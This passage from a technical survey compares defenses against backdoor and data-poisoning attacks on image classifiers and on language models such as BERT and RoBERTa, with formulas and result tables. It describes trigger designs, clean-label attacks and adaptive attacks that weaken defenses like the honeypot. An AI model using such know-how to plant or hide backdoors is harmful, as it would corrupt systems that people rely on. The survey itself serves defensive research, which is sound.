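DBD's average ASR of 17.0% comes almost entirely from one complete failure. On two other datasets, German road signs and a subset of ImageNet, it failed completely in three more cases out of twelve, while ASD's ASR never exceeded 0.8%. One of those failures was against a blended trigger on ImageNet images, where Gao and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% for DBD and Huang and colleagues had originally measured 0.2%. The two groups may have used different subsets or settings. DBD seems to either work almost perfectly or fail completely, as one would expect of a method that trains on its own predictions.

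ASD is also much faster than DBD, which spends most of its time learning features without labels. On CIFAR-10, ASD took under three hours and DBD nearly 13. On the ImageNet subset, ASD took about 7.5 hours and DBD about 62.

ASD does need clean seed images to start from. When Gao and colleagues poisoned up to three of these seeds, the ASR stayed below 5% for all four attacks tested. With four poisoned seeds, it rose to 99.9% for the blended trigger and 98.9% for the clean-label attack, while the other two attacks still failed. A defender who can't be sure that any training image is clean can take 100 seeds from another dataset. With seeds from ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.1% to 92.9% and the ASR was 2.4% to 3.5%.

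*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) uses a poisoned model to help train a clean one. In its tests on CIFAR-10, this method reduced the ASR to around 1% or less and lowered accuracy by about one point, much like ASD. It did better than DBD against most attacks. DBD and an older unlearning method each had a lower ASR in one case, but their accuracy was significantly lower.

### A person names the clusters

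The methods so far get their second opinion on labels from a model, and were tested only on images. *Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds a person's judgment and tests on text as well as images. Its method, LABOR, deletes suspect examples as WeDef does, but it shows how a little human work can produce labels that the attacker had no part in.

In LABOR, the defender trains an ordinary classifier on the supplied labels, and this classifier will learn any backdoor. The defender also sorts the same examples into as many clusters as there are classes, without using the labels. A person looks at up to 20 random examples from each cluster and names the cluster after the class that most of them belong to. LABOR compares the classifier's prediction for each example with the name of its cluster, and deletes the example if they differ.

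If a share $p$ of the examples in a cluster belong to its main class, the chance that a majority of $n$ random examples do is

$$P = \sum_{k=\lceil (n+1)/2 \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With $p = 0.8$, five examples give the right name 94% of the time and fifteen give it 99.6% of the time. For film reviews, with two clusters, the person would read at most 40 reviews.

However, the formula applies only to naming the cluster. The person doesn't correct the examples in the wrong cluster, which make up the remaining 20% however many examples the person reads. Relabelling every example after its cluster would therefore have the same problem as replacing every label with the weak classifier's predictions. Deleting the mismatches avoids this problem but loses clean data. On CIFAR-10 with 500 altered images, LABOR deleted 5,253 images, so at least 4,753 were clean. Accuracy fell by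 only 0.3 points, to 92.7%.

On IMDb, Luo and colleagues inserted a word into 250 of the 25,000 training reviews. LABOR reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 92.6% to 7.8% and clean accuracy from 90.3% to 88.6%. A two-class model without a backdoor and with 88.6% accuracy would have an ASR of about 11%, so the backdoor appears to be gone.

LABOR deleted only 576 reviews, which is hard to reconcile with the reported accuracies. The clustering was 86.4% accurate, so it misplaced about 3,400 reviews. Some of those would escape deletion because the classifier made the same mistake. But the classifier was wrong about only 10% of test reviews, and if its error rate on the training reviews was no higher, at least 970 mismatches should remain. Luo and colleagues don't explain the difference.

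The result on CIFAR-10 is less clear. The ASR fell from 99.7% to 11.7%, and Luo and colleagues describe a similar figure for another trigger as close to random guessing. A benign model is a better comparison, but its expected ASR depends on which images were tested. If the test included triggered images that already belonged to the target class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, then 11.7% is about right for a benign model. If it excluded them, a benign model with 92.7% accuracy should have an ASR below 1%, whereas here more than a tenth of the triggered images were still misclassified as the target class.

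LABOR doesn't work against clean-label attacks, because the cluster and the label match. Luo and colleagues suggest combining it with ASSET, an existing detector that handles those attacks but has trouble with backdoors that respond to the trigger only in images of one class. Against one such backdoor on CIFAR-10, LABOR reduced the attack success rate from 97.8% to 12.2%, and clean accuracy from 93.3% to 90.9%.

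## Reweighting training examples

A defender can leave a suspect label in place and change how much the example counts in training. The weights usually depend on how quickly a model learns each example, so these methods don't need a weak classifier or a person to check the labels. However, they rely on triggers being easier to learn than the real task, which is not always true.

### What a weight does to an example

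With a weight $w_i$ on each example, every training step changes the model's parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Take one of the altered film reviews, with the false label "positive", and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives this label. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, the review pushes the model's score for "positive" upwards by an amount proportional to $w(1-p)$.

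An altered review with a weight of one pushes the model strongly toward its label at first, then less as the model learns that label. A review with a weight near zero hardly affects the model, but many of them can add up. If all 500 altered reviews have a weight of 0.1, together they count about as much as 50 with a weight of one, and Dai and Chen's attack succeeded at least 58% of the time with 50 altered reviews.

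A negative weight reverses the push, as in gradient ascent. The push no longer fades, because $1-p$ grows as $p$ falls, so the model can become increasingly confident in the opposite answer. Methods that use negative weights therefore tend to keep them small or use them only briefly.

### Triggers that a model learns first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images altered. In all nine attacks they tried, the loss fell much faster on the altered images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on altered images was almost zero after two passes over the data. A single pattern explains the labels of all the altered images, whereas recognising a truck takes many features. With BadNets, the loss on altered images also fell faster when a larger share of the images was altered.

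They argue that no attacker can avoid this weakness, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes a poor backdoor unless the attacker poisons more data. Their results only partly support this. The model learned three of the attacks more slowly, yet without a defense these succeeded 88.5% to 99.5% of the time. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defenses, also found that models usually learn altered examples faster, but in some tests with BadNets the loss on them was no lower than on clean examples.

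### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues' method, ABL, first finds a few examples that the model learns unusually fast, then trains the model against them. For the first 20 passes, it uses the loss

$$\sum_i \text{sign}(\ell_i - \gamma)\,\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$ and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The weight is one while the loss is above 0.5 and minus one when it is below, which keeps the loss on most clean images near 0.5. At that level, the model gives the supplied label a probability of about 61%. The same rule applies to altured images, but their loss drops so quickly that they still end up lower.

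ABL then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, all of the isolated images were altered. When Li and colleagues left out the negative weights, only 26% of the isolated images were altered, because the model had also learned many clean images by then.

After another 60 passes of ordinary training to recover accuracy, ABL uses the isolated set $\hat D_b$ and the remaining examples $\hat D_c$ to remove the backdoor:

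$$\underset{(x,y)\in \hat D_c}{\text{mean}}\; L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;-\; \underset{(x,y)\in \hat D_b}{\text{mean}}\; L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

Both terms are averages, so when ABL isolates 1% of the data, each isolated example counts 99 times as much as each remaining example. This helps explain how ABL can work while missing most of the altered images. At a poison rate of 10%, the altered images it misses make up about an eleventh of the first average, while the isolated ones make up all of the second.

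When Li and colleagues deleted the isolated 1% of training images and retrained the model, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100%. It was also 100% when they relabelled those images using the retrained model. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), using the same 1%, reduced it to 3.0%.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%. Average clean accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 89.1% for a model trained on clean data. The undefended models averaged slightly less, at 83.6%, but this isn't evidence that ABL improves accuracy, because Li and colleagues trained them without the image cropping and flipping they used for part of ABL's training.

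How quickly the model learned an attack did not predict how well ABL would defend against it. With ABL, the ASR was below 0.1% for the three attacks that the model learned more slowly. It was 16.2% for an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image and 18.5% for one whose trigger differs from image to image, both of which the model had learned quickly. Li and colleagues suspect that a blended pattern looks too much like something a clean image might contain.

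### The cost of isolating a clean example

Suppose ABL isolates 100 of the film reviews, and 20 of them are short, enthusiastic reviews that really are positive. Deleting those 20 would do little harm, since thousands of similar reviews remain. ABL instead trains the model not to classify them as positive, and gives each one 99 times the normal weight. The model may then rely less on words like "wonderful", which would affect its predictions for many other reviews.

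Running ABL on an unpoisoned dataset tests this directly, because every example it isolates is then clean. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10, from 97.9% to 96.4% on German road signs, and from 89.9% to 88.3% on a subset of ImageNet. Isolating more than 1% of a poisoned dataset finds more of the altered images, but also more clean ones. If a defender isolates 20% of a dataset with a poison rate of 10%, at least half of the isolated examples are clean. Li and colleagues found that ABL worked reasonably well as long as it isolated less than 5%.

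ABL reduced clean accuracy more when Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, reran it with other models. With ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell by about five points on average on CIFAR-10 and by ten on Tiny ImageNet. The largest drop on CIFAR-10, from 94.3% to 79.4%, was under a clean-label attack. In such an attack, even the altered images have correct labels, so raising the loss on them trains the model away from correct predictions. This may explain the drop, but Li and colleagues saw no similar drop in their own test of a clean-label attack.

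### A honeypot in the lower layers

ABL does badly when the model already represents its inputs well before fine-tuning. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) adapted it to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT and pretrained on large amounts of text. At best, 15.6% of the texts ABL isolated were poisoned. After one pass over the data, the figure was between 2.1% and 5.5%, which is no better than random selection if the poison rate was 5%, as in most of their other tests. The ASR stayed between 67% and 91%. They suggest that a pretrained model already represents meaning so well that it learns to classify sentiment before it learns the trigger.

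However, the trigger is still easier to learn from the model's lower layers. Tang and colleagues froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer, using SST-2 reviews poisoned with either the rare word "bb" or a biblical style. Classifiers trained on the lowest layers quickly fitted the poisoned reviews but did poorly on the clean ones. Lower layers mostly represent words and phrases, which are enough to recognise a trigger but not to judge a whole review.

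Their defense attaches such a classifier, which they call a honeypot, to the first layer during fine-tuning. Unlike DARCY's trapdoors, it absorbs the backdoor during training, and the defender then throws it away. To make it concentrate on easy examples, Tang and colleagues train it with the loss

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad q = 0.5$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives to the supplied label. The gradient of this loss is the usual one multiplied by $p^q$, which here is the square root of $p$. A text whose label has a probability of 81% therefore gets a weight of 0.9, and one at 4% gets a weight of 0.2.

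After a first pass in which only the honeypot learns, the main classifier learns too, with the weights

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_H(x)\,/\,\bar L_T > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $L_H(x)$ is the honeypot's loss on the text, $\bar L_T$ is the main classifier's average loss over the last 100 steps, and $c$ is 0.1. If $\bar L_T$ is 0.5, any text on which the honeypot's loss is 0.05 or less gets a weight of zero in the main classifier's training. Tang and colleagues also tried weights that change gradually between zero and one and got almost the same results.

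On IMDb, RoBERTa's ASR without a defense was at least 99.5%. The honeypot reduced it to 5.6% for word triggers, 6.6% for sentences, 19.4% for biblical style and 22.7% for syntactic triggers, and clean accuracy fell by at most one point. On OLID, a set of tweets labelled as offensive or not, the ASR with the honeypot ranged from 4.8% to 29.2%, and accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

### A product of experts

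Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, also train a shallow model to pick up the trigger, but combine its predictions with those of the main model. The shallow model consists of the first few layers of BERT. If it gives class $j$ the probability $b_j$ and the main model gives it $p_j$, the combined probability is

$$\hat p_j = \frac{p_j\, b_j^{\,\beta}}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k^{\,\beta}}$$

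where $\beta$ sets the influence of the shallow model. Both models learn from the loss on this combined prediction, $-\log \hat p_y$, and the defender keeps only the main model.

This amounts to reweighting, although the formula contains no explicit weights. With two classes, an example pushes the main model's score for its label $y$ in proportion to $1-\hat p_y$, whereas in ordinary training the push would be proportional to $1-p_y$. Its effective weight is therefore

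$$w = \frac{1-\hat p_y}{1-p_y}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is one and the main model is undecided about a review, so $p_y$ is 0.5. If the review contains the 3D sentence and the shallow model is 99% sure that it is "positive", $\hat p_y$ is 0.99 and the weight is 0.02. If the shallow model is also undecided, the weight is one. But the shallow model might be 95% sure that a clean review full of obvious praise is "positive", and the weight of that review would be only 0.1.

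On AG News, this method lowered clean accuracy to between 89.8% and 91.8%, compared with 94.5% for a model trained on clean data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the false labels left in the data, but the low weights on easy clean articles may also contribute. They tried four additions meant to make training more tolerant of false labels. One, which explicitly reduces the weight of examples on which the shallow model is very confident, raised accuracy on AG News to between 92.8% and 94.3%. With this addition, the ASR was below 2% for word and sentence triggers but 15.2% for syntactic triggers, ten points above the clean-trained model's. None of the four additions was best in every case.

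The defender also has to choose settings such as $\beta$ without clean data. Liu and colleagues build a substitute test set from examples on which the shallow model is very confident and the main model is not, and treat those examples as poisoned. This is somewhat circular, because the selection is reliable only if the two models have already separated the trigger from the task.

### Letting the weights go below zero

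*BadWindtunnel* (Zhang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reintroduces negative weights for text. It first does a trial training run to estimate which examples are poisoned, then trains the real model on all the examples with different weights.

For the trial run, the defender swaps neighboring letters in some words. This makes the meaning harder to learn but affects triggers less. The defender then trains a model on the noisy texts for one pass and measures how much its confidence rises for each text. The most common label among the 5% of texts with the largest rise is probably the target class. Texts with any other label get a weight of one.

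Within the suspected target class, they fit two overlapping bell curves to the rises in confidence, one for clean texts and one for poisoned ones. If the two are hard to tell apart, they add noise and repeat the trial. The curves give each text a probability $P$ of being poisoned, and its weight in the real training is

$$w = \text{artanh}(0.8 - 1.6P)$$

The weight is about 1.1 when $P$ is zero, 0.4 when $P$ is 0.25, zero when $P$ is 0.5, and −1.1 when $P$ is one. Texts with $P$ near 0.5 therefore have little effect in either direction.

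In tests with BERT on four datasets at a poison rate of 20%, the average ASR was 8.2% and clean accuracy fell by about one point. Style triggers were the hardest to defend against, with an ASR of about 32% on three of the datasets. The table shows clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent for SST-2. The product of experts is the version with explicit reweighting. The methods used different models and poison rates, so small differences between the columns mean little.

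| Trigger | Clean-trained BERT | Honeypot (RoBERTa) | Product of experts (BERT) | BadWindtunnel (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 91.2 / 11.2 | 93.7 / 6.6 | 91.6 / 7.0 | 90.2 / 0.0 |
| Sentence | 91.2 / 21.9 | 92.4 / 7.7 | 90.0 / 15.2 | 91.4 / 0.0 |
| Syntactic | 91.2 / 25.2 | 93.3 / 22.9 | 89.3 / 14.7 | 88.8 / 7.2 |
| Style | Not tested | 93.2 / 20.9 | Not tested | 89.2 / 32.9 |

Zhang and colleagues describe an attack success rate (ASR) of zero as the theoretical optimum, but the BERT model trained on clean data had an ASR of 11.2% for word triggers. A model with an ASR of zero has probably learned to avoid predicting the target class when the trigger is present. Chapagain and colleagues warned about this side effect of gradient ascent.

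### HARVEY: a model that knows only the backdoor

Zhao and Wressnegger's method for images, HARVEY, uses negative weights only in a model that the defender later discards. Other methods look for examples that are safe to learn from. HARVEY trains a model to know the backdoor and little else, which is easier, and uses it to find the altered images. It has four stages:

1. Train a model on all the data and provisionally treat the half with the lowest loss as poisoned.
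2. Train a new model over several rounds. In each round, it learns the images that look most poisoned, then takes one pass over those that look clean, with a weight of −0.01 on the ones it classifies correctly. The defender then uses this model to split the data again.
3. Use the model from the first round to recover clean images from the final poisoned set.
4. Train an ordinary model on the clean images and discard the rest.

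HARVEY splits the data using the loss $C(1-p)$, where $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the probability the model gives to an image's supplied label. It counts an image as poisoned if the loss is below $C/2$, which means $p$ is above one half. The defender doesn't need to know the poison rate.

The table shows averages over six attacks, again with clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in percent. The attacker altered 10% of the images, except in the clean-label attack, which altered half of the target-class images on CIFAR-10 and all of them on Tiny ImageNet.

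| Dataset and model | No defense | ABL | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-1 | 89.8 / 99.5 | 82.8 / 5.5 | 88.9 / 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.8 / 100 | 88.6 / 11.9 | 93.5 / 0.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 57.0 / 99.9 | 47.2 / 16.9 | 57.1 / 0.1 |

HARVEY's highest ASR in any of these tests was 1.8%. ABL's average on Tiny ImageNet combines one complete failure, an ASR of 100% against a blended trigger, with five results below 2%.

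Against BadNets on ResNet-18, HARVEY discarded all 5,000 altered images and about 4,000 clean ones, but accuracy fell by only half a point. A clean image that HARVEY wrongly rejects is missing from the final training set, whereas ABL would train the model against it. Without the negative weights in HARVEY's second stage, clean accuracy fell to between 80.9% and 88.1% in the four attacks that Zhao and Wressnegger checked, because the model kept learning clean images and HARVEY discarded too many of them. The full method took just under an hour on CIFAR-10, about twice as long as ordinary training.

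### Easy examples and slow triggers

Among clean examples, those in the target class are the most likely to look poisoned. By the last round, HARVEY's model has trained on so many altered images with the target label that it also gives this label to most clean images of that class. The third stage therefore uses the model from the first round, which still recognises some ordinary features.

Some classes can also be easier to learn than others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a set of tweets, of which far fewer were hateful than not. When they skipped the search for the target class and fitted the two curves to all the tweets at once, clean accuracy fell by 15 to 42 points, because the curves partly separated the classes from each other instead of clean tweets from poisoned ones.

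The honeypot's threshold $c$ controls how many easy examples the main classifier ignores. On SST-2, raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 83.5%, and raising it to 0.8 lowered accuracy to 67.1%. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 let some poisoned reviews through and raised the ASR from 6.5% to 34.6%. Clean accuracy at 0.05 was still 93.6%, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tell that the threshold was too low.

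The honeypot cannot distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones until it has learned the trigger. When Tang and colleagues trained the honeypot for only 200 steps before starting the main classifier, the attack success rate on SST-2 was 100%, compared with 8.6% after 400 steps. The defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing how quickly the honeypot will learn the trigger.

A model can also learn a trigger more slowly when fewer examples are poisoned. Zhang and colleagues found that their defense was weaker against syntactic triggers at a poison rate of 10% than at higher rates, and they expect it to work poorly when poisoned texts are very rare. ABL was not weaker at the lower rate on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate against it was slightly lower with 1% of examples poisoned than with 10%.

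An attacker who expects such a defense can make the trigger harder to learn. Tang and colleagues left the correct labels on half of the texts that contained the trigger sentence, so that the trigger no longer reliably predicted the target class. This attack still succeeded 93.9% of the time without a defense, and 18.3% of the time with the honeypot. When they also lowered the poison rate and used only three words of the trigger sentence in the training texts, the attack succeeded 24.9% of the time with the honeypot, about three times as often as the ordinary sentence trigger.

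## Relabelling to repair a trained model

Reweighting, like the other defenses that act during training, requires the original training data. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have that data, but they may have a small set of examples they trust, such as a public test set. Several methods repair the model by fine-tuning it on these examples, with labels meant to weaken the backdoor. Some use correct labels, and others use deliberately wrong ones.

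### Giving triggered images their true labels

If the owner of the film-review classifier knew the trigger, they could easily repair the classifier by inserting the sentence about the 3D movie into some clean negative reviews, labelling these reviews "negative" and fine-tuning on them. This copies the attacker's procedure except for the label, so every example contradicts the backdoor rule.

Neural Cleanse, a method for images from 2019, does this after reconstructing the trigger. For each class $t$, it searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Together they should make the model $f$ classify clean images as $t$:

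$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_x L\big(f(x^*),\, t\big) + \lambda\, |m|, \qquad x^* = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the last term penalises large masks. The search normally needs a mask that covers much of the image to make the model classify any image as a truck, but a few pixels are enough if "truck" is the attacker's target class. An unusually small mask therefore identifies the target class and gives an approximate trigger. The defender pastes this trigger onto clean images, keeps their true labels, and fine-tunes the model on them.

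The repair depends on finding the trigger. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) tested Neural Cleanse against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, using 2,000 clean images. Against BadNets, whose trigger is a small patch, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 3.9%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. It had little or no effect on three triggers that change the whole image, leaving the ASR at 90.5% for a faintly blended picture, 86.5% for a striped pattern and 81.6% for WaNet, which warps the image. Neural Cleanse penalises large masks, so it is unlikely to find a trigger that covers the whole image, and the fixed pattern it pastes cannot reproduce a warp.

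Neural Cleanse can also work in one run and fail in the next. Against BPP, an attack that subtly reduces the number of colors in an image, the average ASR over three runs was 33.8%, with a standard deviation of 57.3 points. Two runs near 1% and one near 100% would produce these figures. A trigger that covers the whole image doesn't always defeat the method. It did better on German road signs, reducing the ASR to 6.9% for the blended picture and 17.4% for WaNet.

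### Making a model forget with wrong labels

A defender who can't find the trigger can still fine-tune the model on clean examples with correct labels, but this often changes little. An example changes the model less as the model learns its label. If the model already gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient at that label's logit has a magnitude of only 0.01. The clean examples also don't contain the trigger, so the model never trains on a triggered input with its correct label.

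A wrong label pushes much harder. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.001, the push is 0.999, about 100 times as strong. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, use such labels to make a model forget both its normal task and any backdoor, then teach it the normal task again. Their method, SEAM, has two steps:

1. Give a small set of clean examples random wrong labels, changing them on every pass, and train the model on these. Stop when its accuracy on the same examples, judged by their correct labels, falls below $\min(2/C,\ 0.6)$, where $C$ is the number of classes.
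2. Retrain the model on other clean examples with correct labels, until its accuracy reaches 97% of what it was originally.

With ten classes, the first step stops at 20% accuracy, twice the rate of random guessing. With two classes, $2/C$ would be 100%, so the 60% limit applies instead, and the film-review classifier would stop close to the 50% accuracy of random guessing. If training continued well past that point, the classifier might learn to reverse its predictions, because the only wrong label for a positive review is "negative".

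The second step needs far less data than training a new model, because the first step mostly changes the layers near the output. Zhu and colleagues compared the layers of a VGG-16 image classifier before and after forgetting. The early layers, which detect simple features, had changed much less than the later ones. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 model repaired with 10% of the usual amount of training data reached 91.4% accuracy, while a new model trained on that much data reached 71.8%. The repair took about 12 minutes, compared with three hours to train a model on the full dataset.

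### What the theory proves

Zhu and colleagues support SEAM with the neural tangent kernel, a theory that treats a network as approximately linear near its current weights $w_0$:

$$f(x, w) \approx f(x, w_0) + \phi(x)^\top (w - w_0), \qquad \phi(x) = \nabla_w f(x, w_0)$$

Suppose a defender trains the network on clean inputs $X_F$ with new labels $y_F$. If the features $\phi$ stay fixed, the outputs for any set of inputs $X$ change by

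$$\phi(X)\,\phi(X_F)^\top \big[\phi(X_F)\,\phi(X_F)^\top + \lambda I\big]^{-1} r, \qquad r = y_F - f(X_F)$$

Zhu and colleagues define forgetting as the squared length of this change. The new labels affect it only through $r$, the gap between the labels and the network's current outputs. For an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat, they measure this gap on the "cat" score, where it is about zero if the label is correct and one, the maximum, if it is wrong. They conclude that random wrong labels maximize forgetting, even of a backdoor the defender knows nothing about.

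However, the proof in their appendix is weaker than this conclusion. It shows that wrong labels maximise an upper and a lower bound on forgetting, but the actual amount can fall anywhere between the two. That amount depends on the direction of $r$ as well as its length, because the matrices in front of $r$ stretch some directions more than others. The proof also does not justify preferring random labels, since any wrong label produces the same gap.

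A more serious problem is that the proof treats $\phi(X)\,\phi(X_F)^\top$ as a symmetric, invertible matrix. This matrix measures the similarity between the inputs in $X$ and the clean training inputs, and in general it is neither symmetric nor invertible when the two sets differ. If the network detects the trigger through features that are nearly absent from clean images, the defender's choice of labels will barely change the trigger's effect on the output.

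A second theorem is meant to explain why retraining doesn't bring the backdoor back. It states that retraining on clean data mainly changes the outputs for inputs similar to that data, and Zhu and colleagues argue that triggered inputs are not similar enough. But the forgetting step also uses clean data, so by the same argument it should leave the backdoor in place. The theory thus doesn't explain why SEAM both removes the backdoor and restores the normal task. A simpler explanation is that the retraining examples teach the model to recognise cats and trucks, but never to respond to the trigger.

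Zhu and colleagues also tested the first step directly. They took a VGG-16 model with 92% clean accuracy and a 99% ASR and trained it for one pass on 1,000 clean images, varying how many had wrong labels. As the number of wrong labels rose, accuracy and ASR fell almost to zero, with the ASR falling slightly faster.

### Accuracy and attack success after SEAM

The main tests by Zhu and colleagues covered three image datasets, four network architectures and two attacks. One attack overlays the reflection of another picture, and the other, TrojanNet, merges a small trigger-recognising network into the model. The tests used clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set for forgetting and 10% for retraining. SEAM reduced the ASR from nearly 100% to at most 3.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.4 points.

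To combine the two results, they define a measure called Fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy after repair} - \text{ASR after repair}}{\text{clean accuracy before repair}}$$

For example, repairing a ResNet-18 model with the reflection backdoor lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.1% to 92.1% and left an ASR of 2.1%, which gives a Fidelity of 96.7%. A lower Fidelity could mean that the model became less accurate, that part of the backdoor survived, or both.

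SEAM can also work with much less clean data. Zhu and colleagues ran it on thousands of models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition that the US intelligence research agency IARPA founded. For each model, they had clean data equal to about 0.1% of its training set, or only a handful of examples per class. They compared SEAM with Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, which removes neurons that seem unimportant for clean inputs and then fine-tunes the model. The table gives the average Fidelity for the backdoored models in each round.

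| Round | Task | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Images | 53.4% | 71.3% | 89.8% |
| 4 | Images | 54.2% | 72.8% | 88.8% |
| 5 | Sentiment | 67.3% | 64.5% | 88.3% |
| 6 | Sentiment | 64.2% | 63.4% | 89.2% |
| 7 | Names in text | 61.9% | 67.1% | 92.7% |

SEAM took less than a minute per model, while the other two methods took between 34 and 87 minutes.

Fidelity understates how well SEAM worked on the sentiment models. A benign two-class model with 90% accuracy has an ASR of about 10%, so its Fidelity is at most (90 − 10) / 90, or 89%. The models in these rounds were about that accurate, so SEAM may have removed their backdoors almost completely. This is hard to confirm because Zhu and colleagues don't report accuracy and ASR separately for the TrojAI models.

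For image tasks with many classes, a benign model's attack success rate (ASR) is close to zero, and a Fidelity below 90% means that the repair reduced accuracy or left the backdoor partly working. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 model with the TrojanNet backdoor had a Fidelity of 85.0% when SEAM used only 0.1% clean data. When Zhu and colleagues ran SEAM with the same amount of clean data on models without a backdoor, accuracy fell by about one point. If the backdoored model's accuracy fell by a similar amount, its ASR after the repair was still about 13%.

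SEAM was less effective when the trigger had more in common with the normal task. On CIFAR-10, with 1% clean data for retraining, it reduced the ASR of a clean-label attack to 7–9%. The ASR was still about 22% for Adaptive-Blend, an attack that makes triggered and clean images produce similar activations in the model's inner layers.

Natural backdoors, patterns that a model comes to associate with a class without any attacker, were even harder to remove. Zhu and colleagues found them with the kind of search that Neural Cleanse uses. SEAM reduced their ASRs from 72–85% to 43–60%, and to 29–34% when the retraining images were new to the model.

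The retraining set must also be clean. With one triggered image among 5,000, average Fidelity fell from 98.2% to 95.2%, and with 50 it fell to 65%.

### A harder case: botnet detection

The most serious published failure of SEAM comes from computer security. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) adapted SEAM to a neural network that separates harmless network traffic from botnet activity. The paper's clean-label attack adds the trigger only to harmless traffic. Given clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SEAM did not stop the attack. With 5%, it reduced the attack success rate from about 65% to 30%. With 10%, the rate fell further, but the attack still sometimes succeeded.

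The task having only two classes can't fully explain this, because SEAM seems to have worked on two-class sentiment models with much less clean data. The trigger is probably more important. Severi and colleagues note that triggers for security classifiers usually work only if they use features that matter for the normal task. Retraining on clean traffic may teach the network to rely on those features again, restoring part of the trigger's effect. For the same reason, a network that was never poisoned might misclassify some of the triggered traffic, so the remaining 30% may not all be due to the backdoor.

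Severi and colleagues tested SEAM against one attack on one dataset, had to rewrite it for two classes, and were proposing a competing defense that needs no clean data. Still, their objection to relying on clean data is practical, because it takes an expert to verify that network traffic is harmless and has not been tampered with, whereas almost anyone can check whether a photo shows a truck. SEAM also requires a model that the defender can fine-tune, which rules out the random forests and other tree-based models common in security.

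### Learning from the labels a model did not choose

A model with a backdoor may still recognise what a triggered image shows. In *NT-ML*, Huo and Wolter (2025) trained a classifier on data poisoned with BadNets. For triggered images, it rarely ranked the correct class first, but it ranked that class first or second more than 80% of the time. Their method uses the second-ranked classes as pseudo-labels.

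Suppose an altered photo of a dog has the false label "truck", and the model gives "truck" a probability of 97%, "dog" 2% and all other classes together 1%. If the defender removes "truck" and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, "dog" gets about 67%. In general, for an example with the supplied label $y$, where $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$, the new label assigns

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}} \qquad \text{for each class } i \neq y$$

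Huo and Wolter call these non-target labels, where "target" means the label that came with the example, correct or not. The defender doesn't need to know which examples the attacker altered. For an ordinary photo of a truck, the new label might favor "car", but training with it only compares the classes other than "truck" with each other and doesn't directly lower the score for "truck".

The method can't help with a two-class task such as the film reviews. Removing the supplied label leaves a single class, which always gets a probability of 100%, so the model has nothing to learn. Huo and Wolter tested only datasets with 10, 43 and 100 classes.

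Training on these labels produces a second model, called the student, and the original model is called the teacher. On CIFAR-10, the student's average ASR over six attacks was still 78.3%, down from the teacher's 94.4%. Much of the improvement came from one clean-label attack, whose ASR fell from almost 100% to 46%. The ASR for BadNets fell only from 97.9% to 91.2%.

Most of the repair happens in the second stage, mutual learning, which uses a small clean dataset. The teacher and student both train on the correct labels. The student also learns to match the teacher's predictions, which are more accurate on clean images. The teacher learns to match the student's internal features, which respond less to the trigger. The defender keeps the student as the repaired model.

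The table shows final clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in percent, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Each figure is an average over six attacks, or five for CIFAR-100, where one attack failed even without a defense.

| Dataset | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NT-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1 / 94.4 | 84.4 / 13.2 | 89.1 / 20.7 | 88.0 / 3.3 |
| German road signs | 97.0 / 77.8 | 97.1 / 35.1 | 97.2 / 11.2 | 96.6 / 3.8 |
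| CIFAR-100 | 71.6 / 83.9 | 59.8 / 9.1 | 64.4 / 5.1 | 66.3 / 3.9 |

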